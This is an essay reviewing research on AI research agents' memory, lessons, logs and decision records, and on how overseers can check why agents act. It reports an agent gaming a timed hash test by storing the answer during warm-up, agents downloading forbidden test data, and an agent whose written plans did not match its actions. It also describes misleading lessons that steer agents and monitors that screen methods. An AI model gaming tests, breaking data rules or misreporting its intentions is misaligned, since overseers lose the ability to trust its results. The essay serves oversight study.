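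Searching for lessons that mention the worse tool would have worked no better. Claude Opus 5.5 named the worse tool in 67% of its failure lessons and was never misled, while Grok 4.7 named it in none of them and still switched to it in 10.5% of cases. Testing models only by planting a bare false instruction in their memory would also have missed some vulnerable ones. Kimi K3 never chose the worse tool in 1,024 trials with that instruction, but it did so in 12.5% of cases after reading its own failure lesson.

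Nakayashiki tried two changes to the writing instructions. One added three sentences telling the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what the agent knew at the time, and to recommend a change only if it wasn't. This lowered the rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. The other used one set of instructions for both successes and failures, and invited the model to say so if nothing needed to change. This lowered the rate to 3.1%. Neither worked for every model. Mistral Large 4 went from 16.9% to 18.4% with the added sentences and to 15.2% with the uniform instructions.

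The changed instructions may also make agents slower to learn from failures that do mean something. Nakayashiki tested only worlds in which no tool had really broken and the better tool stayed better, so ignoring the failure was always the right response.

The experiment covers one lesson, which one agent reads once. It does not test libraries of accumulated lessons. The agents named a tool but did not run it. No agent received a plain restatement of the failure without advice, so the lesson may have worked partly by reminding agents of the failure again. All agents also had the full log, and an agent with only the lesson might be easier to mislead.

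Another limitation is that the previous runs were scripted. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents on tasks where their earlier experience had gone out of date. Agents succeeded in 88% of cases when researchers had written the history and included a step that checked the result, and in 46% when the agents had done the earlier task themselves. The agents given the scripted history copied its checking habit. Scripted runs can therefore make agents look more careful than they are, although Nakayashiki's agents did write their own lessons.

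Research agents seldom have 240 earlier runs of each option. If an agent has tried a method five times, a sixth result should change its estimate noticeably, which makes it much harder for an overseer to tell whether the lesson gives that result too much weight. Lucky and unlucky results are also common because training small models gives different results from run to run.

### Reflections on a task nobody set

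A lesson can also be wrong because the agent misremembers what it was trying to do. Dixit and colleagues looked for this error in existing logs of Reflexion agents, which used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early model, and did household chores in a text simulation. The agents had up to 15 attempts at each of 134 tasks and needed at least one reflection for 50 of them.

To find agents that had stopped learning, Dixit and colleagues measured how often reflections repeated themselves:

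repetition rate = reflections that nearly copy an earlier one / (all reflections − 1)

They called a memory frozen if the rate was at least 0.5, which was true of 16 of the 50 tasks. None of the 121 reflections on those 16 tasks named the right object. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine. All 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, although the system restated the correct task at the start of every attempt.

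Anyone who compared these notes with the task description would have noticed the error immediately. The agents didn't notice it and kept acting on the false account. Dixit and colleagues call this memory confabulation.

Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks with the memory wiped before each attempt. Two tasks that had taken seven and eight attempts now took one each, which is good evidence that the reflections had hindered the agent. The agent failed the other 14 within ten attempts even without memory. Dixit and colleagues conclude that these tasks were too hard, but in the original logs the agent solved several of them in fewer than ten attempts. The two sets of runs are therefore not fully comparable, and it is unclear how much the false reflections hurt the agent on those 14 tasks.

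The most successful remedy moved part of the diagnosis from the agent to a small program, which searched the log for actions that had no effect or that the agent kept repeating. The agent then had to explain those failures. After this change, 134 of 156 reflections (86%) named the right object, and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. However, the new prompt also restated the task and asked for exact object names, which probably accounts for part of the improvement. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks, compared with two when it had no memory, so more accurate notes helped only a little with tasks that were beyond the model.

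A slightly newer model, GPT-4o mini, named the right object in all 142 of its reflections, so this error may be rare in current systems. However, the model solved only two of the tasks, and a reflection can name the right object and still give the wrong reason for the failure.

The kind of feedback an agent gets may matter more for research. When agents learned only whether they had passed or failed, memories froze in 32% of the household tasks and 82% of the tasks in a simulated online shop. Memories froze in 17% of programming problems, where tests showed exactly which case had failed. These tasks differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. But an experiment's final score is closer to pass or fail than to a detailed test report. It shows that a training method did badly but not why, so the agent has to supply the reason.

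### Linking each lesson to its run

To measure how often faulty lessons cause failures, Lee and colleagues collected 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed a task that it had solved three times out of three without it. An AI judge compared the runs and traced 52% of the failures to a memory item that the agent had followed. The lesson was wrong in 70 of these cases. In the rest, the lesson did not apply to the task, the agent misused it, or the agent overlooked a better one. The judge found no link to memory in the other 171 cases, which is unsurprising because agents often fail a task on one try and solve it on the next.

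Their remedy, WikiTrace, links every lesson to a summary of why the source run succeeded or failed, and to the complete record of that run. The agent starts with all the lessons in its prompt, along with instructions to open the source run when a lesson lacks detail, contradicts another lesson or comes from a failed run, or when one of the agent's actions fails.

Lee and colleagues tested this on eight sets of tasks, including simulated science experiments, crafting puzzles and customer service. The agent scored 79.5 on average without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with both the lessons and the links. With both, it failed 4.5% of the tasks it could usually solve without memory, compared with 6.5% with the lessons alone. When rerun without memory, it failed 9.7% of those tasks by chance. The links raised the cost per task by 17%.

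In one crafting puzzle, a lesson from a failed run ruled out a procedure that another lesson recommended. The agent with links to the runs opened the successful one, saw that the procedure worked, and discarded the bad lesson. The agent with the same lessons but no links followed the bad lesson and failed.

In the three simulated text worlds, the agent opened source runs in 22% of its attempts at easy tasks and 44% at hard ones. In 43% of the attempts where it opened one, the evidence changed its plan. It gained most when it looked because something had gone wrong. But the agent with links also did better in attempts where it opened nothing, and in those it reported using fewer lessons. The instruction to check sources may have made it more cautious about lessons in general, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the links.

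Links from lessons to the runs behind them would let a person check a doubtful lesson without searching the whole log, but they don't guarantee that the lesson is right. Lee and colleagues note that the summary of a failed run is a model's guess at what went wrong and may be mistaken.

This works best for lessons that come from a single run, as all of WikiTrace's do, but research lessons often compare many runs. Checking "schedules rarely help" means looking at 28 runs, and a link to any one of them would settle very little. The most useful link would lead to a table of all 28 outcomes with the crashes marked.

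### Whether notes stay readable over a long project

Notes that begin as clear sentences could turn into private shorthand after months of rewriting. Whether they do is an open question, because studies of long-running memory mostly test whether the agent can still use its notes. Agents usually write for themselves, which is some reason to expect this drift. The memory file in *Is this machine playing?* includes the instruction "Put yourself in the mind of your future self reading this file." A future copy of the same model may understand abbreviations that a human reader would not. This doesn't show that drift happens, and the models that Emmons and colleagues tested on short problems wrote readably by default.

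There is better evidence that notes lose content while each sentence stays clear. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) followed an assistant built on GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, that managed its own notebook about a user. Early on, the assistant recorded the user's preferred cosmetics brand as a preferred "store". When it later needed the brand, it gave one that a neighbour liked, because that was the only note mentioning cosmetics. After session 24, a single update deleted 86 notes and left five. By session 50 the notebook had grown back to 126 notes, all in plain English. An overseer reading it then would have seen no sign that most of the early record was missing.

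A research agent with the same fault might lose the information that an apparent dead end was only a crash, or lose all record of a dead end and use its budget to try it again. Saving a copy before each rewrite would let an overseer find such losses by comparing versions, and text files take up very little storage.

The volume of notes is a simpler obstacle, as it is with logs. A system that writes up to three lessons per run could have 3,000 after a thousand runs, and an overseer would have to read them and find any that contradict each other.

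Readability over time would be fairly easy to measure. A researcher who had not followed the project could read random samples of notes from its first week and its sixth month, and say what each note recommends. Comparing these answers with the linked runs would show whether the notes had become harder to understand, less accurate, or both.

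## Whether agents act on the lessons they write

Even a clear, accurate lesson can have no effect on what the agent does next. The agent may already do what the lesson advises because of its training. The lesson may be too general to favour one option over another, or the rest of the prompt may outweigh it.

### Changing the lesson and watching the agent

To find idle lessons, Zhao and colleagues changed them and watched for a change in behaviour. Their changes are cruder than rewriting a lesson to recommend the opposite, but a program can apply them to any lesson. On the lesson from the 40-run example, they would look like this:

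| Intervention | What the prompt contains |
|---|---|
| Remove | No lesson, and no heading to introduce one |
| Empty | The heading that introduces past lessons, with nothing under it |
| Corrupt | The lesson with some key words garbled, so that it no longer quite makes sense |
| Irrelevant | A general remark on another subject, such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion" |
| Filler | Rows of meaningless symbols |

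Comparing "remove" with "empty" shows whether the heading alone has an effect. For records of whole runs, Zhao and colleagues emptied the record, shuffled its steps, or replaced it with a run from an unrelated task.

A change in behaviour does not prove that an agent used a lesson's content, because any change to a prompt can affect what a model does. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) makes this point about robots that choose movements partly from a memory of earlier events. The stronger evidence came from giving a robot the memory of the opposite task history. The robot then moved towards the target in that memory, which was the wrong target for its task. If a research agent follows a lesson rewritten to recommend the opposite, that is the same kind of evidence.

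The effect of a lesson can also fade. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) proposes inserting a helpful, misleading or unrelated passage at the first decision, at every decision, or only after the agent has taken a few actions. The tester records whether the passage changed the agent's action, whether the change lasted, and whether the agent recovered from bad advice.

### Four agent systems with altered memories

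Zhao and colleagues tested four systems. ExpeL gives the agent a list of general rules and records of successful runs. Dynamic Cheatsheet updates a short memory of solution ideas as it works and retrieves similar past problems. G-Memory serves a team of agents that share run records and insights. ReasoningBank supplies only lessons. The tests covered 13 models and nine sets of tasks: four of factual or technical questions, two of mathematics problems, one of simulated household chores and two of web browsing.

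Agents depended heavily on the records of past runs and much less on the lessons. With its memory intact, G-Memory running on the model Qwen3-235B completed 78.4% of 134 household tasks. Swapping in unrelated reference runs lowered the completion rate to 47.8%, while replacing the lessons with symbols lowered it only to 77.6%, or one task fewer. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps in the agents' own earlier runs cut the success rate from 75.4% to 47.0%, while altering the lessons had small and inconsistent effects.

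Part of this gap probably exists because run records contain more than judgment. ExpeL uses past runs as worked examples, which show the agent which commands the environment accepts and in what order they tend to work. Losing these examples would hurt an agent even if it had learned nothing from them about which strategy to prefer.

ReasoningBank gives its agents lessons but no run records, so if the lessons seem unused, the reason can't be that the records already supply everything the agent needs. Zhao and colleagues tested it on shopping, content-management, forum and map websites. Removing the lessons lowered success on all four, but corrupting them, replacing them with irrelevant remarks or filling the space with symbols made little difference and sometimes raised success slightly. Three other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, showed the same pattern.

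The usual test compares an agent with and without its library, and by that test the lessons work. But if symbols work nearly as well, an overseer can't safely conclude that the agent follows the lessons, or that correcting an entry would correct the agent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent may respond to the presence or style of a block of text. For example, a heading that mentions past experience might lead the model to plan more carefully, but the study doesn't test this.

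Across six Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones completed more tasks but were still much less sensitive to changes in lessons than to changes in run records. In ExpeL, each model writes its own rules, so the larger models should also have had better rules to follow. The newest models in the study date from early 2026, and nobody has repeated the full set of tests on the current generation.

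### Three proposed causes

The first cause Zhao and colleagues propose is that the lessons are often vague or do not fit the task. They looked at web tasks where the agent succeeded without lessons but failed with them, and sorted the failures by whether the lessons distracted the agent from its goal, led it to rely on outdated assumptions about a page, or made it jump to a conclusion. Distraction was the main problem for the smaller models, accounting for 79% of such failures for Qwen3-32B on shopping sites. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on map tasks, half of the failures came from premature conclusions.

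One of these tasks asked how much refund to expect for a cancelled order. Without lessons, the agent opened the order's details and correctly answered $365.42. With lessons, it noted that "Memory Item 3" advised against opening the details when the total was already visible, followed that advice, and reported $2,126.32 from a different order. The failure cases are evidence that lessons can mislead, and they count against the idea that agents generally disregard lessons.

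The second proposed cause is a bias inside the model towards the current run. Zhao and colleagues estimated how strongly each part of the prompt influenced the output, using gradients, which measure how much the output would shift if a word's internal representation changed slightly. Lessons had consistently low influence, past runs had a moderate amount, and the current run dominated in the model's later layers. However, they measured this just before the agent's final action, when most of the work is done. A lesson could already have shaped the opening plan, and that effect would be counted as influence from the current run.

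The third cause is that some tasks give a model little use for past experience, because it already knows enough to answer. On two further sets of 100 questions that require combining several facts, Qwen3-32B answered 62 and 48 correctly with its lessons and run records intact. Altering either the lessons or the records changed the first score by at most three questions and the second by at most five.

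### What an unchanged score can hide

These tests mostly compare success rates, which can stay the same even when a lesson changes the agent's choice. Suppose that in the 40-run example, the agent picks data filtering in 90 of 100 trials with the lesson and 50 of 100 without it. If either direction reaches the target accuracy in 60% of trials, the agent succeeds about 60 times in both conditions. Comparing success rates would suggest that the lesson had no effect, but it led the agent to choose filtering in 40 more trials, which matters to an overseer who wants to know why the agent chose it.

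Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 53% of one set of questions correctly with ExpeL's rules intact and between 47% and 56% with altered rules. With 100 questions, chance typically moves a score near 50% by about five points, so altering the rules may have had no effect or a modest one. The 30-point losses from altering run records are far too large to be chance. The evidence that agents rely more on records than on lessons is therefore much stronger than the evidence that lessons have no effect.

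A model may also already know the advice in a lesson. One rule in the study was to look up the exact name when search results are ambiguous, which a capable model would probably do anyway. Deleting it changes nothing, but a redundant lesson can still accurately describe how the agent behaves. Prior knowledge can't explain the ReasoningBank result, though, because removing lessons the agent already knew should not have hurt its performance.

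The interventions also replaced sensible lessons with text that a careful reader would ignore. An agent that disregards rows of symbols might still follow a plausible lesson that points the wrong way, as the agent with the refund task did. Replacing lessons with symbols tests whether their content contributes to success, but testing whether lessons can steer the agent requires a credible, contrary one. The second test matters more if lessons may be wrong.

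*From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) measures choices more directly. It restores an agent to a saved point and compares the probability of each possible next action before and after adding one lesson. In one example, a lesson written from a failure cut the probability of "open" from 0.935 to 0.005 and made "heat" the most likely action. In another, a navigation hint moved the agent from "go to" to "look", and the system's check rejected the hint. These are selected single-step examples, so they show that a lesson can determine an action but not how often it does. The same measurement would suit a research agent choosing between several directions, since it doesn't require running any experiments.

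### When to expect a lesson to matter

Text in memory affects an agent's behavior most clearly when it contains something the agent cannot get elsewhere. *Is this machine playing?* describes game-playing agents that learned to shatter rocks into extra building blocks. The researchers erased every mention of the technique from one agent's memory files and ran it again. The average number of towers it built fell from six to two, the most it could build with the 12 blocks provided at the start. Its scores on three other goals did not change. Because the agent lost only the skill described in the erased text, this is much better evidence that it had been using the text than a general drop in performance would be.

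In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), developers trained agents to save notes to files before the system replaced their working context. Blanking the notes when the context was replaced cut later success by 14.1 percentage points, and substituting notes from a different task of the same type cut it by 11.5 points. A strong effect is unsurprising, because these agents had lost their earlier context and had been trained to rely on their notes. The notes also recorded progress on the current task, which is different from a general lesson about which research direction to prefer.

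Agents also seem to rely more on lessons when the evidence is unclear. In Nakayashiki's experiment, lessons drawn from chance failures changed agents' choices mostly where the log was ambiguous. The experiment recorded which tool the agent named, so it could detect shifts that a success rate might miss.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), the group behind the faithfulness tests, also studied when agents consult past experience. In *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents*, they let agents decide during their reasoning whether to retrieve it. In household tasks with ReasoningBank, Qwen3-32B did so about 2.2 times per task, mostly at the first step or after repeated failed searches. GPT-5.2 never did. Models tended to retrieve experience when they were less certain of their next words. When two of the models asked for past experience and the researchers gave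 them blank text instead, success fell by 1 to 8 percentage points. So agents usually benefit from the content of the lessons they ask for, but only modestly.

Letting agents ask for lessons also gives an overseer a record of when the agent opened its library. If a strong model never opens it, the lessons can't explain its choices. If it opens an entry, the overseer knows which one to examine, but still has to test whether the entry affected what the agent did.

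General advice on a familiar task is therefore likely to have little effect on what an agent does, while specific information about an unfamiliar task is likely to matter. Research agents encounter both kinds of lesson. "Check the baseline first" is standard textbook advice, but "data filtering helped in five of 12 runs" exists only in the agent's own records. Lessons should also have more influence when an agent is choosing between two untried directions, because the choice is uncertain. But if the prompt also contains the full logs, a lesson may add little, as Wei and colleagues found when they compared records with and without lessons. These predictions come from tasks that mostly do not involve research, so it is worth looking at systems that do.

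### A reason for every record

*Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that requires agents to respond to records of past failures. After a failed attempt, a separate curator agent writes a short record with fixed categories, such as whether the code or the method failed, whether the failure is local or general, and whether to retry, change method, narrow the claim or abandon the route. The nine crashes in the 40-run example would be recorded as local implementation failures marked "retry". Before its next attempt, the research agent must mark each record as adopted or rejected and justify the decision.

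Wang tested this on equations in which a steep wave front interacts with smaller waves. Earlier runs had produced 58 records, 43 of them about failures. For every new experiment, the agent listed the records it used and the records it deliberately avoided, and explained in one sentence how they shaped the proposal. In one case, its first simulation became unstable. The agent cited a record that gave a suitable strength for a damping term, and rejected a setting about 13 orders of magnitude weaker, which another record recommended for smooth waves. It added the damping term and changed nothing else, and the second simulation passed.

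An overseer reading those fields can see which evidence the agent says it relied on and check whether the proposal matches. Someone who knows the equations could notice that the agent had carried over a record from the wrong setting and correct the record before the next round. A library alone is less useful because it doesn't show which entries the agent had in mind.

But the agent writes the explanation itself, and a model that must give a reason for every record will do so even for records that had no influence. Agents solved none of three problems without any records, one with only the successes, and all three with only the failures or with both, which suggests the bank mattered as a whole. This comparison cannot confirm a claim about a single entry, and it rests on one attempt per problem in each condition. In the damping case, the agent noted that the cited record came from exactly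 the same starting wave, so the agent was closer to looking up an answer than to exercising judgment.

### The next step with and without experience

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, measured the effect of an agent's experience without asking the agent for an explanation. They stopped runs on machine-learning and software-optimisation tasks near the midpoint and continued each in two ways. One agent kept its accumulated experience, while the other started from the same code without the earlier conversation, notes or code comments. The difference between the scores of their next saved versions is the effect of the experience on that step. Comparing only the first version matters because an agent that continues for longer may rediscover what the researchers erased.

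Across 32 tasks, experience raised the average score of the next version for six of seven models. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the gains ranged from 0.036 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.145 for LongCat-2.0. Kimi K2.7 Code's average score fell by 0.013, although experience helped it on 17 tasks and hurt it on 10.

Comparing versions of an agent with and without its memory can reveal more than their scores do. GPT-5.5 had learned that one way of sorting numbers performed poorly on a task, and the version without that memory immediately used it again. DeepSeek V4 Pro had tried a stronger algorithm once, measured it as slow and dropped it. The version that remembered this verdict stayed with a weaker method, while the version without the memory tried the algorithm again, implemented it correctly and did better. An overseer who sees both versions learns that the DeepSeek agent was still relying on its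 earlier verdict, and that the verdict was wrong.

Two different directions can get the same score in this comparison, so an overseer would need to read the code as well. The comparison also erases the conversation, notes and comments together, so it can't identify which lesson made the difference. The code that both agents inherit already contains past judgment, such as settings that the first agent tuned over many runs. A small gain may therefore mean that the first agent's experience had already improved the code both agents start from.

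Li and colleagues also tested written lessons on their own, by having a model summarise one task and giving only the summary to fresh agents on another. The effects were uneven. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score rose by 0.093, and its complete failures fell from 13 of 57 runs to none. Claude Opus 4.7 spent six rounds applying a caching trick from the earlier task that was useless on the new one because the inputs hardly ever repeated. Gemini 3.1 Pro recorded "semantic mocking" as a useful technique and then, on a task about computing hashes quickly, stored the answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed test. In the last two cases the lesson clearly shaped the agent's actions, and an overseer reading it beforehand could have predicted the problem.

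For three models, lessons produced an average gain of 0.035, compared with −0.007 for access to the full files of the earlier project. This seems to contradict the faithfulness study, but Zhao and colleagues put selected run records directly into the prompt, while Li and colleagues' agents had to decide which of the project's files to open. Raw experience may work better than lessons only when the relevant parts have already been selected for the agent.

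Models also gained more from their own lessons than from another model's. GLM-5.2 improved by 0.040 with its own lessons and got worse by 0.012 with LongCat-2.0's. LongCat-2.0 did worse with lessons from GLM-5.2, the stronger model, than with its own. The differences are small, but they raise the possibility that a lesson works partly because of knowledge its author already has and a human reader may lack.

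### Following a citation to a change

*Auto-Alpha* (Cai, Deng et al., 2026) describes agents that develop rules for ranking stocks by expected return and keep a searchable library of lessons from earlier investigations. In one run, the agent read an entry recommending two extra statistical controls for a certain kind of rule, cited it in its plan, and added the controls without changing the rest of the rule. The Sharpe ratio, which divides average return by its variability, rose from 2.954 to 3.345. None of the six later variants did better.

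In another run, the agent questioned whether similar advice applied to its rule and tested it. One control raised the ratio slightly, from 3.189 to 3.220, but adding a second lowered it to 3.106, so the agent kept its original settings. An overseer can follow each step here, from the entry to the plan, the code change, the result and the decision. The second run is especially informative because the agent tested the lesson before deciding whether to follow it.

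An agent could leave such a trail even if it would have added the same controls anyway, since they are standard in the field. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their records do not rule this out. The rise in the ratio shows that the change helped on historical data, not what prompted it. A trail also covers only the entries that the agent cites. If a lesson led the agent to avoid a whole family of ideas, there would be no change in the code to trace.

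Combining citations with interventions could address some of the weaknesses of each. The overseer can use a citation to choose which entry to remove, and a saved decision fork provides a place to remove it. Comparing the agent's proposals with and without the entry uses model calls but no experiment time. Removing some uncited entries in the same way would check for lessons that influence the agent without appearing in its reasons.

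## Experiment logs and records of why a direction was chosen

To test why an agent took a direction, an overseer needs to know what the agent ran, what it concluded, and what reasons it gave at the time for taking that direction and not pursuing the other options. An experiment log records what the agent ran, a lesson records what it concluded, and a decision record gives its reasons.

### Run 41 in three records

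In the 40-run example, the log lists every run, including the nine learning-rate schedules that crashed, and the lesson recommends data filtering over schedules. A decision record for run 41 might look like this:

"I considered a new schedule with smaller batches, a stricter filter, and a new way of distorting the training images that I haven't tried so far. I chose the stricter filter because filtering helped in 5 of 12 runs, while schedules helped in 3 of 28. I expect a gain of 0.5 points, and I will drop filtering if the next three runs each gain less than 0.1."

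| Record | What an overseer can learn from it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Every run with its settings and score, including the crashes | How the agent weighed the runs, and what else it considered for run 41 |
| Lesson | The conclusion the agent drew | Which runs the agent counted, and whether the conclusion decided run 41 |
| Decision record | The options, the figures the agent used, and what would change its mind | Whether the stated reason was the real one, and which options never occurred to the agent |

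The "3 of 28" in the decision record shows that the agent counted the crashes as failures, a mistake that can't be seen in the lesson. Someone with only the log has the facts needed to avoid this mistake but can't tell that the agent made it.

None of the three contains a result for the schedule that the agent didn't run. If run 41 gains 0.4 points, that schedule might have gained 0.1 or 0.9. The gap in evidence also widens over time. If the agent stays with filtering until run 80, the log will hold 52 filtering runs and the same 28 schedule runs, and filtering will look like the source of nearly all progress partly because the agent stopped trying schedules. A decision record at least describes the rejected option in enough detail for someone to run it later. Kanke's study avoided the problem by running every proposal, which is practical when experiments are short. With longer experiments,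 an overseer could run the rejected options for a small random sample of choices.

Even a very large log can omit the judgment behind each action. Kalinin, Slautin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond FAIR Data*, analysed about 118,000 timestamped events from several years of work on a microscope that scans surfaces with a fine tip. From the saved files alone, they could reconstruct working sessions, likely tip changes and recurring sequences of actions. In sessions that people appeared to have paced by hand, operators spent 31.8% of the measuring time on retries, imaging the same spot again with different settings. This was more time than they spent on any other action. Each retry implies that the operator found the previous image inadequate, but the files don't show what was wrong with it, or whether a person, a script or an agent was in control.

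### Choices that agents did not mention

*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from interviews with 12 researchers and research engineers who used coding agents daily or almost daily, on runs lasting from under 30 minutes to over 19 hours. All 12 had trouble reconstructing what an agent had decided and why.

Some of the unannounced choices were about research direction. One researcher saw an agent discard promising hypotheses without any visible reasoning. Another described points where the agent could have made five different decisions and picked one as a matter of taste, without mentioning it. Other choices were small details that changed the results. One participant discovered by accident that the agent had capped a sample at 20 when the design called for 2,000. In another case, one faulty condition in the code invalidated a whole experiment, and the researcher caught it only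 because they knew the field well enough to find the result suspicious.

Written plans did not solve this, because they set the task but did not specify which hypotheses to test first or how to resolve ambiguities. One engineer confirmed that the agent had followed the plan, but later found an error in how it had carried out one step.

Participants delegated more when they could see that an agent's decisions made sense for their question. One participant, whose agent sometimes listed the options with its reasons, followed its top recommendation 80% of the time. The recommendations may have been good, or a well-presented list of options may have been persuasive. The interviews don't show which, and the difference matters to an overseer.

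An abandoned direction is especially hard to find in a linear log. It leaves nothing in the final results, so a reader has to search the middle of the log for something they may not know exists. To address this, Suh and colleagues built Atlas, a workspace that shows a run as a tree with the research goal at the root. The branches are the paths the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out, and Atlas gives the reason for each ruled-out path. In their illustrative scenario, a researcher returns to an overnight run and sees that the agent found six directions and pursued three. The agent dropped one of the others because the literature left the question underspecified. The researcher disagrees and marks that direction for another look.

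Suh and colleagues then asked 14 researchers to review two long runs each, one in Atlas and one in an ordinary chat workspace with access to the complete transcript. Participants reported that they understood the agent's decisions better and had a much lower workload with Atlas. These results are self-reported, and a tree of reasons can seem clear even when the reasons are inaccurate.

### Sending another model through the record

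An overseer who doesn't know what to look for can also ask a second AI system to search the record. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system designed for this. Its agents investigate one hypothesis per round, and between rounds a scientist can select, edit or replace the next one. The system saves every query, report and version of the code as a checkpoint. An audit agent, which takes no part in the research, can use the checkpoints to answer a scientist's questions, trace a claim to its evidence or reproduce a result.

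To test how much the checkpoints help, Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from each of three systems that had worked on classifying variable stars. They altered 25 of each 50 to make the results look better, and repeated this with five different selections. They then had an auditing model look for the altered claims and measured its success with the F1 score. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of altered claims that the auditor found with the share of its flagged claims that had been altered.

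The strongest auditor scored 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's checkpoints but only 0.268 with the report alone. The lower score corresponds to finding roughly four to eight of the 25 altered claims. A report can therefore contain misstated results that a careful reader would have little reason to suspect.

The other two systems also left extensive records, but auditors did worse with them. Kosmos, an AI scientist, leaves notebooks and transcripts for each part of its work. Its report now gave a coverage figure of 58.7% instead of the true 44.3%, and only three of six auditors noticed, because the relevant summary only pointed to another file that held the correct figure. The other system was a plain coding agent that had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors overlooked the missing warning about this, although the agent's records contained the evidence, scattered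 across separate experiments. So a complete log can fail the cost condition even for a machine reader.

Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in a paper that one of the system's runs had produced. Four had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent. The second group found an average of 3.5 planted errors each, compared with 0.25 in the first group. With four people in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain, and the comparison can't show how much of it came from the checkpoints and how much from the audit agent.

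The audit agent also found that research agents in an earlier run had downloaded test data they were supposed to avoid. It identified the round in which this happened, and the team restored an older checkpoint and continued with tighter restrictions.

These audits compare the claims in a report with what the system did. An agent's stated reason for a choice is harder to check this way. If an agent writes that it chose a direction because of a promising result in round 3, auditors can use the checkpoints to confirm that the result existed and was in the agent's memory, but not that the agent would have chosen differently without it.

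### Ten weeks with one research log

Other systems make the agent record its reasons before each experiment. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, asked a single agent to improve an unusual kind of image-recognition network. Over about ten weeks and 2,400 GPU hours, it ran roughly 100 experiments, each changing one thing. Before each experiment, the agent wrote down its motivation, the exact change, the budget, and either the published work it relied on or a note that the idea was its own extrapolation. Afterwards it added the result and a short interpretation. The agent read the log at the start of a session, so the log served as its memory as well as the researchers' evidence about its behaviour.

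An agent that depends on its own notes benefits from accurate ones. When Safdar and Saadeldin briefly dropped the fixed template to reduce the amount of text, they found that the agent's decisions became measurably worse, though they give no figure. This suggests that the notes influenced its choices. It doesn't show whether the written reasons mattered, because the template also covered settings and results, and losing those may have hurt the agent's decisions more.

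The log also let the researchers compare what the agent wrote with what it did next. In the final phase, the agent adopted a new component that raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91%, then tried five narrow variations on it, all of which failed. During this time it repeatedly wrote that it should switch to a fundamentally different kind of component, but each time its next experiment was another variation. Someone who read a single entry would have expected a change of direction, and could find the mismatch only by comparing each entry with the experiment that followed. A program could help with that comparison.

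Some causes of the agent's choices do not appear in any entry. The workflow undid any change that did not beat the current best design. Any agent that follows this rule will take small steps from its best design so far, and Safdar and Saadeldin judge that the rule explains most of their agent's caution. But the entries contain a technical argument for each small step, so an overseer who relied on them would miss the main reason.

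The research brief also suggested directions that the agent never pursued on its own initiative, such as training the network to imitate a larger one. The agent logged only the experiments it proposed, so the log has no record of why it didn't pursue these directions. Safdar and Saadeldin infer that the agent preferred ideas close to its most recent success.

This was one run of one agent on one problem, and Safdar and Saadeldin present their account of the agent's biases as a hypothesis. The mismatch between the entries and the experiments is better supported, because the record contains both.

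### Method papers frozen before training

The most thorough use of reasons written in advance comes from Anthropic, in a study published in August 2026, four months after its experiment with agents working on how weak models can supervise strong ones. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten kinds of unwanted behaviour to reduce in small open models. They included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). For each behaviour, four AI "librarians" first wrote a shared survey of published methods. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating this cycle:

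1. The agent starts a fresh session. It reads the survey, a leaderboard of all methods so far and a memory file of what it has already tried and how each attempt scored. It searches the web and ranks a few candidate methods.
2. It writes up its top choice as a short paper with no results in it. The paper covers the motivation, at least five related works, the training objective, the data and the settings, and declares whether the method uses other models or test data.
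3. The system freezes the paper under a permanent identifier. One monitor, also an AI model, reads the code and rejects methods that break the rules, for example by using test data. Another compares the paper with the code and rejects the method if they differ materially or if the paper omits something a reader would need to repeat the work.
4. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
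5. A separate program scores the trained model, and the result goes to a forum that all five agents can read, together with the frozen paper.

The agents produced 1,601 methods. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed. The best methods' results ranged from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. For all ten behaviours, the top method on the leaderboard also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen.

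Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and because the agents' score is the best of about 150 attempts, which includes some luck.

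Chen and colleagues then tested whether people should choose the direction. In 30 runs, the agents started from one human idea, which they had to implement faithfully before they could change or drop it. In another 30, they chose their own direction. Both sets reached similar scores, and giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. So an overseer can't count on a better outcome just from choosing where the agent starts, at least for problems with clear tests like these. The result doesn't show that human ideas are useless, since every run drew on the same kind of literature survey.

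The agents' own directions varied little. For sycophancy, 98% of methods followed a well-known 2023 paper and trained the model on its own answers after filtering out the sycophantic ones. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one of two answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature. The agents also responded to their results, moving to preference optimisation on two behaviours once it began to score better.

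An overseer who reads one of these papers finds a specific argument for a specific method. They would have to compare hundreds of the papers to see the literature's influence, which shows in nearly all of the arguments reaching the same conclusion.

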